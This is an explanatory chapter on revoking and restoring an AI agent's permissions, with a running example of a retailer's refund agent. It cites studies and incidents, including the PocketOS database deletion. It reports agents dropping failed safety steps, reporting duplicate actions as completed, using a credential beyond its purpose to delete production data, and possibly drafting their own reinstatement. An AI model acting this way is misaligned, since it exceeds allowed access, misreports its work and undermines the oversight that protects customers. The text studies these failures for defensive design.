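Even with a perfect record of used tokens, an agent can repeat an approved action by asking for a new token. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who approves one transfer of $500. The agent makes the transfer with a single-use token, but the bank's reply gets lost. The agent then asks for permission to make the same transfer, receives a new token, and sends another $500, using the user's approval twice without reusing a token.

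One study tested agents using models from three families on 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome. Across 10,152 runs, the agents repeated an equivalent request 39.8% of the time.

| Uncertain outcome | Runs with a repeated request |
|---|---|
| The reply gets lost | 58.0% |
| The request times out | 46.0% |
| The result is ambiguous | 31.0% |
| Another agent takes over, or the agent restarts | 24.0% |

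CapLease, the researchers' design, keeps one permanent record for each combination of an action and a user's confirmation. If the agent repeats a request, it receives the existing record with its remaining uses, whereas a system that tracked only tokens issued a new token each time. Each use is *issued* when the user has approved it, *prepared* when the service has admitted it for execution, and *committed* when the tool has confirmed the result. Revocations go through the same ledger, so a revocation either comes first and prevents the action from starting, or comes after the action has begun.

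CapLease prevented every excess use in 12,000 tests that killed and restarted its processes at different points, as long as the receiving service recognised repeated requests. An ordinary server database with the same records and stages did just as well, so Xu and colleagues attribute the protection to the permanent record and not to the tokens' design. The retailer can add such a record to its existing payment service without adopting a new kind of credential.

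The guarantee assumes that nobody can roll back the ledger. If an engineer restored the ledger from a backup, it would be missing the refunds sent since then, and the agent could send them again. The restore tool can prevent this by raising the epoch before it copies any data. Every grant in the restored ledger is then out of date, so the lost counts no longer matter. A manager has to reissue the grants, which is inconvenient but safe.

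CapLease also relies on people describing the tools correctly. When the researchers wrongly marked tools with side effects as read-only, CapLease let through 97% of the security cases. Requests with the same effect can also look like separate actions if they are worded differently. Rules written for each tool reduced such evasions from 13.9% to 0.9%.

### What the live record has to contain

A list of current permissions isn't enough to work out which ones should remain after one is revoked. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two histories that lead to identical permissions. For example, the retailer's returns agent may have received its refund permission only from the refund agent, or from a manager as well. Once the retailer revokes the refund agent's permission, the returns agent should keep its own only if the manager granted it too. A table that lists only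 "returns agent: may send refunds" is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from it whether the returns agent should keep its permission.

With N people and agents below the owner, Choi and colleagues prove that at least

2^(N(N−1)/2)

histories can agree on everything that anyone can currently do or pass on, and still call for different decisions later. The proof starts with a chain in which the owner grants a permission to the first agent, the first to the second, and so on. There are N(N−1)/2 possible extra grants that skip a link. None of them changes who has access today, but each can become the only remaining support for someone's access after other grants disappear. For 10 agents, the formula gives 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion. Storing the distinction takes only 45 bits, however, so the retailer has no reason to economise. It should keep the full record of who granted what to whom.

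Some revocation rules can also let removed permissions return. Under what Choi and colleagues call *persistent-edge* revocation, the system removes only the named grant. Grants that depended on it stay in storage without effect, but become active again if their source regains its permission. Suppose the retailer uses this rule, and a month after the incident a manager lets the refund agent send refunds of up to $50. The returns agent's old permission, which came from the refund agent, would become active again that day, though nobody had decided to restore it. *Cascading* revocation prevents this by deleting dependent grants as soon as they lose their support. The retailer should choose cascading revocation, or at least give the dependent grants an epoch that has passed.

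Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models can keep track of such changes. They built pairs of cases with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers, and counted a pair as solved only if the model answered both cases correctly. Given a short summary of events, four models each solved between 0 and 2 of 16 pairs. When a trusted source supplied the current decision, they solved 15 or 16. In another test, two models had to maintain their own record over several updates. One solved 57 of 96 pairs using its own record and 94 when given an exact ledger, while the other solved 61 and 88.

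An agent's own notes are thus a poor source for what it is allowed to do. Enforcement outside the model doesn't depend on the quality of those notes. In each of two sets of 128 runs, one model made eight unauthorised attempts. In one set, the system only advised the model and carried out all eight. In the other, the system checked the ledger before acting and blocked all eight.

A restore can also leave the retailer with two agents, if the engineer starts a copy from a checkpoint while the original is still running. If each has a limit of $500, they can send $1,000 between them. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime system that rechecks an agent's permissions when copying it. The copy gets no revoked, expired or limited-use grants, and none of the actions that were pending at the checkpoint. Its budget comes out of the existing one. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*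 (2026) also considers agents that replace themselves with new versions, where the old version, its successor and a restored copy may all have a claim to the same permission.

### Memory that survives a clean restore

Even if every service applies the full test, the agent's memory can still cause harm because it affects how the agent uses the permissions it regains. Suppose the memory contains a false note that a customer has changed bank accounts. A month later, under a new grant from the current epoch, the agent refunds a real order from this customer, within the limit, but sends the money to the wrong account. The refund meets every condition of the test unless the grant also specifies the account.

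Such influence can be stored in notes, in cached plans for unfinished tasks, and in *skills*, the procedures and scripts that some agents save from earlier work. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission to store an item from *activation authority*, the item's right to influence a later decision. For example, an investigator may need an old note that the agent should never read again. The paper also observes that an attack needs only one path to succeed, whereas a recovery must address every place where the item, or anything derived from it, could become active. It found little evidence on repairing derived items in the research it surveyed.

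Marking a note as revoked doesn't reliably keep it from the agent. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five major agent memory systems, and none withheld revoked facts in every case. Agents acted on those facts even when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. The problem persisted when the agent itself wrote a revoked fact back into memory, and querying the same store again gave no independent check. A separate filter between the agent and its memory helped, even for a system that had no revocation marks for the filter to read. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that summaries, search indexes and copies can bring contaminated material back after an apparent clean-up.

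Removing only the harmful notes is also difficult. In *MemSecBench* (2026), attempts at selective repair often deleted useful memories along with the harmful content. The rate of removing the harmful content was 30.2 percentage points higher than the rate of removing it while keeping the useful memories.

*memorywire* (2026) reports on PurgeBench, a test that plants 30 harmful entries in an agent's memory and scores the repair. With E for the share of harmful entries removed, U for the share of useful ones kept, and R for resistance to the harmful ones reappearing, the score is

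2EU / (E + U) × R

A repair that removes every harmful entry but keeps only half of the useful ones, with R at 0.9, scores 0.6. Doing nothing and wiping the memory both score zero. Tools that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the planted entries were plausible false statements with no suspicious wording. Recording where each entry came from, and rolling the memory back, worked much better. The same developers built memorywire and the test, so an independent comparison would be useful.

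Wiping the memory is a better option for the retailer than its PurgeBench score suggests. The agent can look up orders without remembering old conversations, so it can work almost as well with an empty memory while employees decide what to restore. The retailer should save a complete copy of the memory with the evidence before deleting anything.

| Saved item | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Notes from conversations | Quarantine them, and return a note only after an employee has checked it against its source |
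| Keys, passwords and approvals in notes | Delete them, and revoke each one at the service that accepts it |
| Notes about the agent's own permissions | Delete them; the agent can ask the live record |
| Cached plans and queued tasks | Delete them, and have a person assign new tasks |
| Learned skills and scripts | Quarantine them, and rebuild the useful ones from code that an employee has reviewed |
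| Summaries and search indexes | Delete them, and rebuild them from notes that have passed the check |
| Copies of order data | Delete them, and rebuild them from the order system |

The retailer should rebuild summaries and indexes last, after it has checked the notes. Otherwise, the search index will include the false notes, and deleting a note later may leave its text in the index.

Sorting the notes is practical only if the agent's software recorded each note's source and date when the agent wrote it. With those records, an employee who finds one false note from a customer's email can pull every other note from the same email and everything the agent derived from them. If the records are missing, the employee has to judge each note by its content, the method that scored 0.036. In that case the retailer would do better to leave the whole memory in quarantine and let the agent build a new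 one.

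## Deciding which interrupted actions may continue

Deleting the agent's queued tasks stops the refunds it had not yet sent, but not the ones it had already sent to the payment service. Suppose the agent asked the payment service at 13:59 to refund $80 to a customer, and the connection dropped before a reply arrived. At 14:00 the retailer withdrew the agent's permission. The customer may already have the money, may get it later, or may never get it, and the retailer can't tell which from its own records.

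If someone sends the refund again, the customer may receive $160. If the retailer treats the missing reply as a failure, it will count $80 as unspent when that money may already have been sent. If it abandons the refund, the customer may never get the money. Marla and Bhatnagar, who studied a very similar case, conclude that a program resuming the work has to answer three questions separately.

- May it send a new request now?
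- Can the old request still take effect?
- Is there enough evidence to close the case?

In the case of the $80 refund at 14:05, the agent doesn't have permission to send refunds, the money may have arrived, and the case is still open. Each of these can change without the others. A manager might let the agent send refunds again next week, but that wouldn't show whether the $80 arrived. An entry in the payment service's ledger can close the case even if the agent never regains its permission.

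### Checking without paying

The evidence usually has to come from the payment service, so someone must be able to request it. Looking up a refund moves no money, so the retailer can allow lookups under a new read-only grant while refunds stay blocked. As in Marla and Bhatnagar's tests, a program with only this permission can record a refund that has already happened but can't send another.

Some payment companies already support this split. According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, a business can give a key read, write or no access to each type of resource. The retailer can therefore revoke the agent's old key and issue a new one that can only read refunds. If the retailer had only a key with full access, it would have to either leave the $80 unresolved or restore the agent's power to pay.

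Read access carries some risk because refund records contain customers' details. The retailer should limit the lookups to refunds from before the stop, and preferably have an employee or an ordinary program run them, since an agent that confused two customers' accounts this morning could also misread the ledger.

### Four ways to resume a refund

Marla and Bhatnagar tested four recovery policies on LangGraph and Temporal, two systems that save a workflow's progress so that another process can take over. They scripted a single refund and interrupted it at various points, in some cases also withdrawing permission. They also simulated three kinds of payment service. One recognised repeated requests for a limited time, one could report outcomes but didn't catch repeats, and one did neither. With 14 schedules of events, this gave

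14 schedules × 3 services × 4 policies × 2 systems = 336 histories

A checker then compared each result with a full record of payments that the recovering program had no access to. The two systems produced identical results, as expected, because they ran the same policy code. The table shows the results for one system. A *request key*, usually called an idempotency key, is an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request.

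| Policy after the interruption | Passed, of 42 | Correctly completed | Left unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again on the old approval, with a new request key | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Check current permission, then send again with a new request key | 36 | 15 | 6 |
| Send again with the original request key | 31 | 16 | 0 |
| Check the record of the old request and never resend it | 42 | 21 | 6 |

Every policy also correctly denied 15 refunds that had no valid permission before the program prepared them.

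Relying on the old approval failed 12 times because the payment service treated each repeat as a new refund, though the program reported success every time. In six of these cases, the permission was also gone by the time of the repeat.

Checking permission first prevented the six repeat refunds that were no longer allowed. The other six refunds were still paid twice, because a permission check doesn't establish whether the first refund failed.

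Reusing the request key prevented some duplicates. Nine histories still contained a duplicate, because the service either ignored keys or no longer had a record of the one being reused. Six repeats also went out without current permission. Since only 11 histories failed, at least four had both faults. Part of this score comes from the test's own rule that every repeat needs current permission. Some systems deliberately let a program redeliver a request that someone has already approved, and Marla and Bhatnagar warn against marking those systems down for breaking a rule they weren't designed to follow. The strict rule suits the retailer, though, because the retailer stopped the agent for sending money to the wrong accounts. If the first attempt never arrived, repeating it could make a wrong payment that hadn't yet happened.

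Request keys expire in practice too. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* recommends repeating a request with the same key for up to 24 hours after a lost connection, then stopping to find out what happened. Stripe may delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and it treats a request that reuses a deleted key as new. If the retailer's review took two days, an employee who then repeated the $80 refund with its original key could pay it twice.

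Checking the record without resending passed all 42 histories but left six refunds unresolved. For three, the payment service couldn't report the outcome, and for the other three, the request was still pending when the program checked. Even when a service reported nothing, the program could close a case if the system had received and saved the reply before the interruption. The retailer should therefore save each reply before doing anything else with it.

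A policy passes this test if it breaks no rule, even if it leaves a refund open. The schedules Marla and Bhatnagar describe don't include a request that is lost before it reaches the payment service. If that happened, a program that never resends would leave the customer without the money until a person stepped in. The policies, the simulated services and the checker come from one project, and no language model made any of the decisions. The counts are good evidence of how each policy can fail, but they don't show how often it would.

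### Why finding nothing proves little

Looking for the refund and resending it only if it isn't there can still produce a duplicate when the first request is on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this approach with nine recent models, which carried out simulated tasks such as billing and emailing customers while Li made some of their requests fail. When a request had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six most capable models repeated the action in 0.5% of cases, because they looked before they retried. When the request was still on its way, the same models repeated it in 56% of cases, because they looked, found nothing and sent it again before the first request arrived.

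Li's tasks ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates that a lookup could have prevented rose from 29% to 51% among the weaker models and from 4% to 7% among the most capable ones.

Li also proves that looking can't solve the problem alone if the service doesn't accept request keys. Suppose that lookups lag behind events by λ minutes, and that the agent always completes its task within T minutes when the original request never takes effect. It can do so only by sending the request again. Now suppose the original request does take effect, but after a delay of d minutes, where

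d > T + λ

If a request is delayed, every lookup before the agent resends it returns the same result as if the request had been lost. The agent therefore sends it again, and both requests take effect. If lookups lag by 2 minutes and the agent allows itself 10 minutes before resending, any request that takes more than 12 minutes will happen twice.

Waiting helps if the service guarantees that a request takes effect within a known time or not at all. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of tasks right. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, a program that waited an hour got only 84% right. A program that used request keys got 94% right with hardly any waiting. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. Li chose the pattern of delays, so the percentages would differ for a real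 payment service.

A lookup can do harm if people or models trust it too much. When the simulated service had no lookup, the most capable models usually asked a human operator, and they duplicated 13% of the affected actions. With an up-to-date lookup, they duplicated 28%, because they relied on a search that couldn't show requests still in transit. A safeguard had a similar effect on GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model. When the safeguard's messages included a promise to check before any retry, the model asked the operator less often, and its rate of duplicates from late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

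The agents rarely detected their mistakes. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so the retailer can't use the agent's report to close the $80 refund case.

### Cancelling the old request

Cancelling the old request would ensure that the $80 couldn't still go out, but the retailer can't do this just by deleting its own copy, because the request may already be in transit. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) proposes allowing a replacement only after the service confirms that the old request had no effect and that the service will refuse that request if it arrives late. Until then, the amount stays reserved. After confirmation, the system allows exactly one replacement, which takes over the same reservation.

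The service has to keep a record of the cancellation for as long as a late copy of the request could arrive. It also has to ensure that either the cancellation or the payment succeeds, but not both, even if they are processed at the same time. Many services may not offer these guarantees. When a service doesn't, Tong and colleagues leave the request open and allow neither an automatic retry nor a replacement.

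The researchers tested the procedure in Stripe's test mode, which moves no real money. In 30 trials, Stripe cancelled the first payment, refused a later attempt to confirm it, and accepted one replacement. In 30 others, the researchers sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same moment. The cancellation took effect every time, so these trials don't show what happens if the payment goes through first. The trials also involved charges to customers rather than refunds, so the retailer would have to find out whether its own service can cancel a refund.

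### When recovery leaves out a safety step

Some of the interrupted work may never have reached the payment service. Suppose the retailer later gives the agent a new permission to send refunds, and the agent resumes an unfinished refund. The task includes checking that the account belongs to the customer, but the program that checks this is down. The agent may look for another way to finish and send the money without the check.

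Agents did something similar in *The Detour Is the Danger*. Seven models worked on 12 tasks that each required a safety step, such as scanning a report for sensitive information before uploading it, or copying a file before changing it. When the researchers made the safety step itself fail, agents dropped the protection afterwards in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when the faults were random. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed its task, so a manager who checked only the finished work would have seen nothing wrong. An attacker could exploit this behavior without giving the agent any instructions, for example by using up the quota of a shared scanning service.

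The difference between 41 and 9 overstates how much worse targeted faults are, because the agents also encountered them more often. Agents also worked without a required protection in 84 of 251 runs in which nothing failed. GPT-4.1 mini skipped the protection from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults, while DeepSeek Flash kept it in all 36. Five of the seven models belong to series from 2024 or 2025, so current models may have different rates.

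Better information didn't reliably solve the problem. In another experiment, agents received signed evidence that a safety step had not succeeded, and a tool confirmed the evidence was genuine. In 68 runs, they still attempted the unprotected action.

### Tying requirements to effects

*The Detour Is the Danger* proposes ARGUS, a defence that attaches each safety requirement to an effect instead of a sequence of steps. If the retailer told its agent to run the account check and then send the refund, an agent that switched to another payment tool might skip the check. An ARGUS-style requirement would forbid sending money to an account without current proof that it belongs to the customer on the order, whichever tool the agent uses.

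ARGUS enforces such requirements in three stages.

1. It keeps a list of the requirements and the evidence that the agent has met them. Calling a scanner doesn't count as evidence unless the scan succeeds. The evidence applies only to the exact file and destination, so it lapses if the file changes.
2. If the agent proposes a new plan, ARGUS can try it out on an isolated copy. A plan to copy a file and then edit it passes. A plan to edit the file and then copy it fails, although both leave a backup behind.
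3. Just before each real action, ARGUS checks the requirements again.

The researchers compared this with no enforcement in 864 runs with four models. All 97 violations occurred in runs without enforcement, and none in the 576 runs with it. This is expected of a gate that inspects every action and applies the right rule, so the amount of work that enforcement left unfinished is more informative.

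| Model, when the safety step failed | Tasks finished safely with blocking alone | With blocking and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9 of 35 | 21 of 33 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 28 of 36 | 35 of 35 |

The guidance consisted of trusted messages about what was missing and how the agent could still provide it. It made less difference for the other two models. DeepSeek V4 Pro finished nearly every task with blocking alone. Without enforcement, it completed all 36 tasks but only 19 with the required protection, so comparing completion rates alone would have made the unsafe version look better. The isolated trials probably contributed little to these results, since ARGUS accepted only 23 plans.

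In a separate scripted test, live permission checks refused all 112 actions based on outdated authority, and fixed checks refused none. To create these cases, the researchers revoked or expired a permission between planning and action, changed its holder, scope or version, changed the policy behind it, or made the permission service unavailable. With four kinds of work and four set-ups for each, this gave

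7 changes × 4 kinds of work × 4 set-ups = 112 actions

The version of ARGUS with fixed checks had nevertheless passed every test involving outdated plans, reused approvals and forged evidence. The retailer could also run many tests on its recovery system without discovering that a revoked permission still works. To catch this, at least one test has to revoke a permission while a task is under way.

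ARGUS protects only the actions that pass through it, and only if its rules are correct and nothing changes between the last check and the action. It therefore complements the payment service's epoch check, which rejects an old grant no matter how the request arrives.

### Choosing what to do with each pending action

The retailer has four options for each interrupted action. It can *complete* the action by recording that it has already happened or by finishing it under a current permission. It can *cancel* the action if nothing has happened yet and the service can ensure that nothing will. It can *compensate* for an action that has already caused harm by taking a further action to repair the damage. If the retailer can't tell what happened, it should *hold* the action as unknown.

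Compensation needs its own permission, and after the 40 refunds an employee should carry it out. It also has limits because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, a refund can't undo an unauthorised disclosure.

Holding a refund also has a drawback, because the customer may be waiting for the money. Zhou and Zhang note that reserving an amount indefinitely can block useful work, while releasing it too early can allow a second payment. The retailer should therefore give every open case an owner and a date for the next check. Suppose that after a week an employee estimates a 5% chance that the old $80 refund has arrived or still will. Paying again would cost the retailer an average of $4 in duplicate payments (0.05 × $80), which seems a fair price for settling the matter. The employee should record this as a new refund and keep the old case open, so that somebody notices if the first payment arrives.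 This reasoning works for small sums, but not for irreversible actions.

While a case is open, the retailer should assume whichever outcome would be more dangerous to overlook. For example, it should assume that a refund was paid and that an unanswered request to create an API key succeeded.

| What the retailer finds | Decision | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger shows the refund in the right account | Complete | An employee records the payment and sends nothing |
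| The refund is missing, but the service still recognises its request key | Complete | An employee checks the account and repeats the identical request with the same key |
| The refund is still in the agent's queue | Cancel | An employee deletes it, and sends a new one if the retailer still owes the money |
| The account check failed before the agent sent the refund | Cancel | An employee repeats the check before sending anything |
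| The service has the request and can block it permanently | Cancel | Nobody sends a replacement until the service confirms the block |
| The money went to the wrong account, or went out twice | Compensate | An employee recovers it and pays any customer who is still waiting |
| A deployment stopped halfway | Compensate | An engineer restores the previous version without the agent |
| The service finds no refund, but an old request could still arrive and its key has expired | Hold as unknown | The amount stays reserved until the next check |
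| The service can't report what happened | Hold as unknown | An employee asks the bank or the customer |
| A request to create an API key got no reply | Hold as unknown | An engineer searches for the key and revokes it if it exists |

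## Who may return authority

Most of the recovery steps end with a manager issuing a new grant or an employee sending a payment, so the retailer has to decide who can do these things and through which account. A *recovery account* is the human or machine identity with the power to restore systems and reissue permissions. At 14:05 the refund agent can't send any refunds, but the recovery account can give it permission to send refunds of any size. Anyone who steals this account's credential, alters the program that uses it or misleads the person who signs for it can obtain whatever the account can grant. The agent can do the same if it gets the account to act on its behalf.

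### The confused deputy

A powerful program can do harm on someone else's behalf without anyone taking control of it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a nearly true case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare let its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, write to files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler overwrote the records because it had permission to write to that file, even though the user did not.

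Hardy attributes the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission for the directory, and no way to specify which one it was using for each file. Checking file names would not have solved this, because users sometimes had good reasons to send output to another directory, and someone would have had to update any list of sensitive files whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers *capabilities*, references that identify a resource and carry permission to use it. Users would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and this user had none for the billing file.

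The retailer's restore tool could cause the same kind of accident. Suppose the tool can write to all of the company's storage, and the agent is allowed to ask it to restore damaged files. If the agent asks for last night's copy of the permissions table, the tool will put the refund permission back. To prevent this, the tool should use the requester's permissions for anything the requester names, and its own wider permissions only for internal work such as writing its log. The agent's request then fails because the agent can't write to the permissions table.

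A manager can become a confused deputy by signing whatever the agent has drafted. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps with a decision from the authority to make it. A trusted directory can show who may receive a report, but a request in a document to copy in someone else doesn't authorise the agent to do so. Even a plain "yes" counts as approval only if it comes from someone with the authority to give it. The retailer's permission service should therefore check the approver's identity itself and ignore any message forwarded by the agent in which a manager appears to agree.

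### Separating the roles

The system may not restore its own authority, so the stopped agent can't approve, edit or execute its own reinstatement. If it could edit a request after approval, it could change a $50 limit to $5,000.

| Role | Who has it | What it allows | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | The engineer who investigated the incident | Writing a request that names the permission, its limits, its expiry date and the evidence | Signing the request |
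| Approving | A manager with no refund target to meet | Signing or refusing that exact request | Changing the permissions table |
| Executing | A small program that uses the recovery account | Carrying out a signed request once | Acting on an unsigned or altered request |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a similar division for an agent that diagnoses a failed software release. The agent can read the logs and propose returning to an earlier version, but a person or a separate policy authorises that one operation, and the credential for it expires after a single call. An agent can reasonably propose repairs to other systems, but an employee should write any request that concerns the agent's own permissions, because whoever drafts a request also selects the evidence that the manager sees.

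The recovery account should have narrow powers. If it can set the refund agent's limit no higher than $500 and can't grant permission to create keys, a thief who steals the account can't exceed those limits either. Its credential should work for one grant and expire within minutes, and a log that the account can't edit should record each use. Jarmak also warns about indirect routes to authority, such as taking on an administrator's role, editing an access policy or finding a stored administrative token. Anyone who can deploy code to the program that executes the grant controls the recovery account, so neither the agent nor the engineer who proposes the grant should have that access.

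A correctly signed request can still result in a grant that is too broad. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user approves sending one summary to one person, and the system issues a general credential for sending mail. The retailer's manager might similarly approve ten refunds of $50 while the permissions table records only "may send refunds". The executing program should compare the grant it has issued with the signed request.

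The retailer can test the arrangement by submitting a request, refusing it, and checking that the agent still can't send a refund. It should also approve a narrow request and check that the agent can do only what was approved. Jarmak recommends repeating such tests after any change to a role, a tool or a route of delegation.

### One token for a database and its backups

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took one request and nine seconds, according to the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. While working in a test environment, the agent came across a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It found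 a Railway token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage domain names and didn't know it could also delete production data.

Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively an administrator's. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious, so PocketOS ended up with a token that could access its entire account. A token for a single project would have limited where the agent could delete things but, as Abdelwahab describes it, would not have limited the agent to one kind of action, such as changing domain names.

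Crane believed that the backups were gone too, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Jarmak, who uses the incident as an example, writes that nobody could recover the backups, but Railway has since recovered the database. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps offsite backups for disasters. The token gave access to the backups PocketOS could see, but apparently not to the offsite copies.

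Within about a week, Railway changed its software so that volumes deleted through its programming interface would remain recoverable for 48 hours, as they already did when a person deleted them from the dashboard (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the backups too. A delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time and the agent can't shorten the delay. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a company that didn't notice until Monday would have missed the 48-hour window.

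The refund agent may need to know when the last backup succeeded, which it can learn from a read-only status page. Following Jarmak, the retailer should keep the agent from reaching any credential that can delete or overwrite a backup or shorten its retention period. The incident logs need the same protection because the manager who signs the next grant relies on them.

### Three key holders to open, one to close

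The retailer also has to store the recovery account's credential somewhere, and HashiCorp's Vault is a useful model. HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal* explains that a Vault server always starts *sealed*, meaning it can find its stored data but can't decrypt it. Almost nothing works in this state except unsealing and a status check, so restarting Vault doesn't restore access to the secrets.

By default, Vault splits the key for unsealing among several people using a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. HashiCorp's *operator init* gives the default as five shares, any three of which are enough. If s is the secret and a and b are random numbers, each person receives one point on the curve

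f(x) = s + ax + bx²

Three points determine the curve, and with it s, the value at x = 0. Two points fit a different curve for every possible s, so two people who pool their shares learn nothing about it. (The real calculation uses a finite set of numbers, which this property requires.)

If the retailer has a 90% chance of reaching each holder within an hour, independently of the others, it can reach at least three of the five about 99% of the time. If it needed all five, it would succeed about 59% of the time. A thief with a 5% chance of obtaining any given share has about a 0.1% chance of obtaining three. The real risk is probably higher, because a message that deceives one holder may deceive the others.

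One operator with the highest privileges can seal Vault, but unsealing it takes three people. The same imbalance suits the refund agent. Any employee can stop its refunds, but only a new grant can restore them. Unsealing Vault makes every stored credential available again unless it has expired or been revoked, so the retailer still has to review each permission separately.

HashiCorp's *Sealing best practices* recommends quarterly drills and a process for replacing key holders who leave. Because depending on several people is inconvenient, many companies will prefer *auto-unseal*, in which a trusted device or a cloud provider's key service decrypts the root key whenever Vault starts. The company must then trust that provider and protect the credentials Vault uses to reach it. If the provider's key service is down, Vault can't start, and if someone permanently deletes the key, the company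 can't recover its data even from backups. Vault also issues recovery keys, again five with a threshold of three by default, which can authorise sensitive operations but can't replace the provider's key.

Auto-unseal also weakens an emergency stop. If an operator seals a server during an intrusion, it stays sealed only until it restarts or enough people unseal it with recovery keys. An engineer who restarts it for routine maintenance unintentionally makes all its secrets available again. The retailer could keep auto-unseal for ordinary restarts and, during an incident, suspend Vault's access to the cloud key without deleting the key itself.

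### When the person who applied the lock is away

Any three key holders can open Vault, whether or not they know why someone sealed it. OSHA, the US federal workplace safety regulator, instead assigns the decision to restore a machine's power to a particular person. Under its standard 1910.147, workers lock a machine's power source off before they service it. Normally only the worker who attached a lock removes it, because that worker may still be inside the machine.

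If the worker is absent, the employer can direct someone else to remove the lock, but only if it has prepared a specific procedure with at least three steps and trained people to follow it. According to Compliance Training Online's *Device Removal*, the employer must demonstrate that the procedure provides "equivalent safety" to removal by the worker.

1. The employer verifies that the worker isn't at the site.
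2. It makes all reasonable efforts to tell the worker about the removal.
3. It makes sure that the worker knows before starting work there again.

J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, reproduces an interpretation of the rule under which an employer may use a master key only by following the same procedure. Under that interpretation, "one person, one lock, one key" remains the preferred practice.

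The retailer can have the engineer who stopped the refunds place a hold in her own name. If a colleague is still inspecting the agent's memory, he can add his own, and refunds stay blocked until both holds are lifted. Lifting a hold lets the manager consider a new grant of authority but, like a manual reset, doesn't return authority by itself. If the engineer is asleep when someone wants her hold lifted, her manager confirms that she is unreachable, reads her reasons in the incident record, and makes sure she knows the hold was lifted before she next works on the agent. Otherwise she might run a test believing that the agent can't send money.

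A worker has a strong personal reason to remember a lock, but an engineer may forget a hold for weeks. The hold should therefore have a review date but no expiry date.

### Emergency access

Many organisations keep an emergency account, often called "break-glass" access, for cases where waiting would do serious harm and no approver is available. The retailer should use it mainly for urgent refunds that employees send while the agent stays stopped.

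Emergency access might expire after an hour, and any permission an employee grants with it should expire too. Otherwise, one hour of access could leave the agent with a permanent permission. Opening the emergency account should alert at least two other people through a channel that the agent can't block. Someone who wasn't involved should review its use the next working day, and anyone who needs a permission for longer has to request it the usual way. The account also has to work when the normal login system is down, so the retailer should store its credential separately and practise using it.

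Emergency access can become the normal route. If ordinary approval takes four hours and the emergency account takes two minutes, busy employees will describe more of their problems as emergencies, mostly in good faith. If 30 of the year's 40 grants come through the emergency account, the retailer in practice lets one person approve almost anything and checks afterwards. Speeding up the ordinary route seems better than abolishing the emergency account, which the company would need in a real emergency. For example, the retailer could use pre-drafted grants and an on-call signature for other low-risk permissions, as it plans to do for order-reading.

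### Approvers who agree too easily

Separate roles help only if the approver examines the request. The best measurements of this come from coding agents that ask for permission before each risky command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

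During coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one routine prompt with a dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it, according to a summary by Hyrax, a software vendor. The rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing human review with an automated system. Paid testers may also care less about a project than its owners do, so owners could catch more.

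A second signature helps less than one might expect. If two approvers each catch 13.6% of dangerous requests independently, together they catch

1 − 0.864² ≈ 25%

and if the second signs because the first did, the figure stays near 13.6%.

Reinstating an agent is a larger and rarer decision than approving a command. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands, although they may reject many just because the plans are poor. For a manager who sees a few reinstatement requests a year, habit is probably a smaller risk than being rushed by waiting customers and a colleague asking for a signature.

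The retailer can help with both by wording and grouping its requests carefully. Jarmak warns that a stream of nearly identical requests trains reviewers to approve by reflex, and advises asking for one approval per meaningful decision while keeping deletions and changes to credentials or policies separate. Zhou and Zhang suggest stating in a request what additional access it would give and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. In the refund request, the retailer could state that the agent would be able to send $500 in total and that employees could send the same refunds by hand in two hours.

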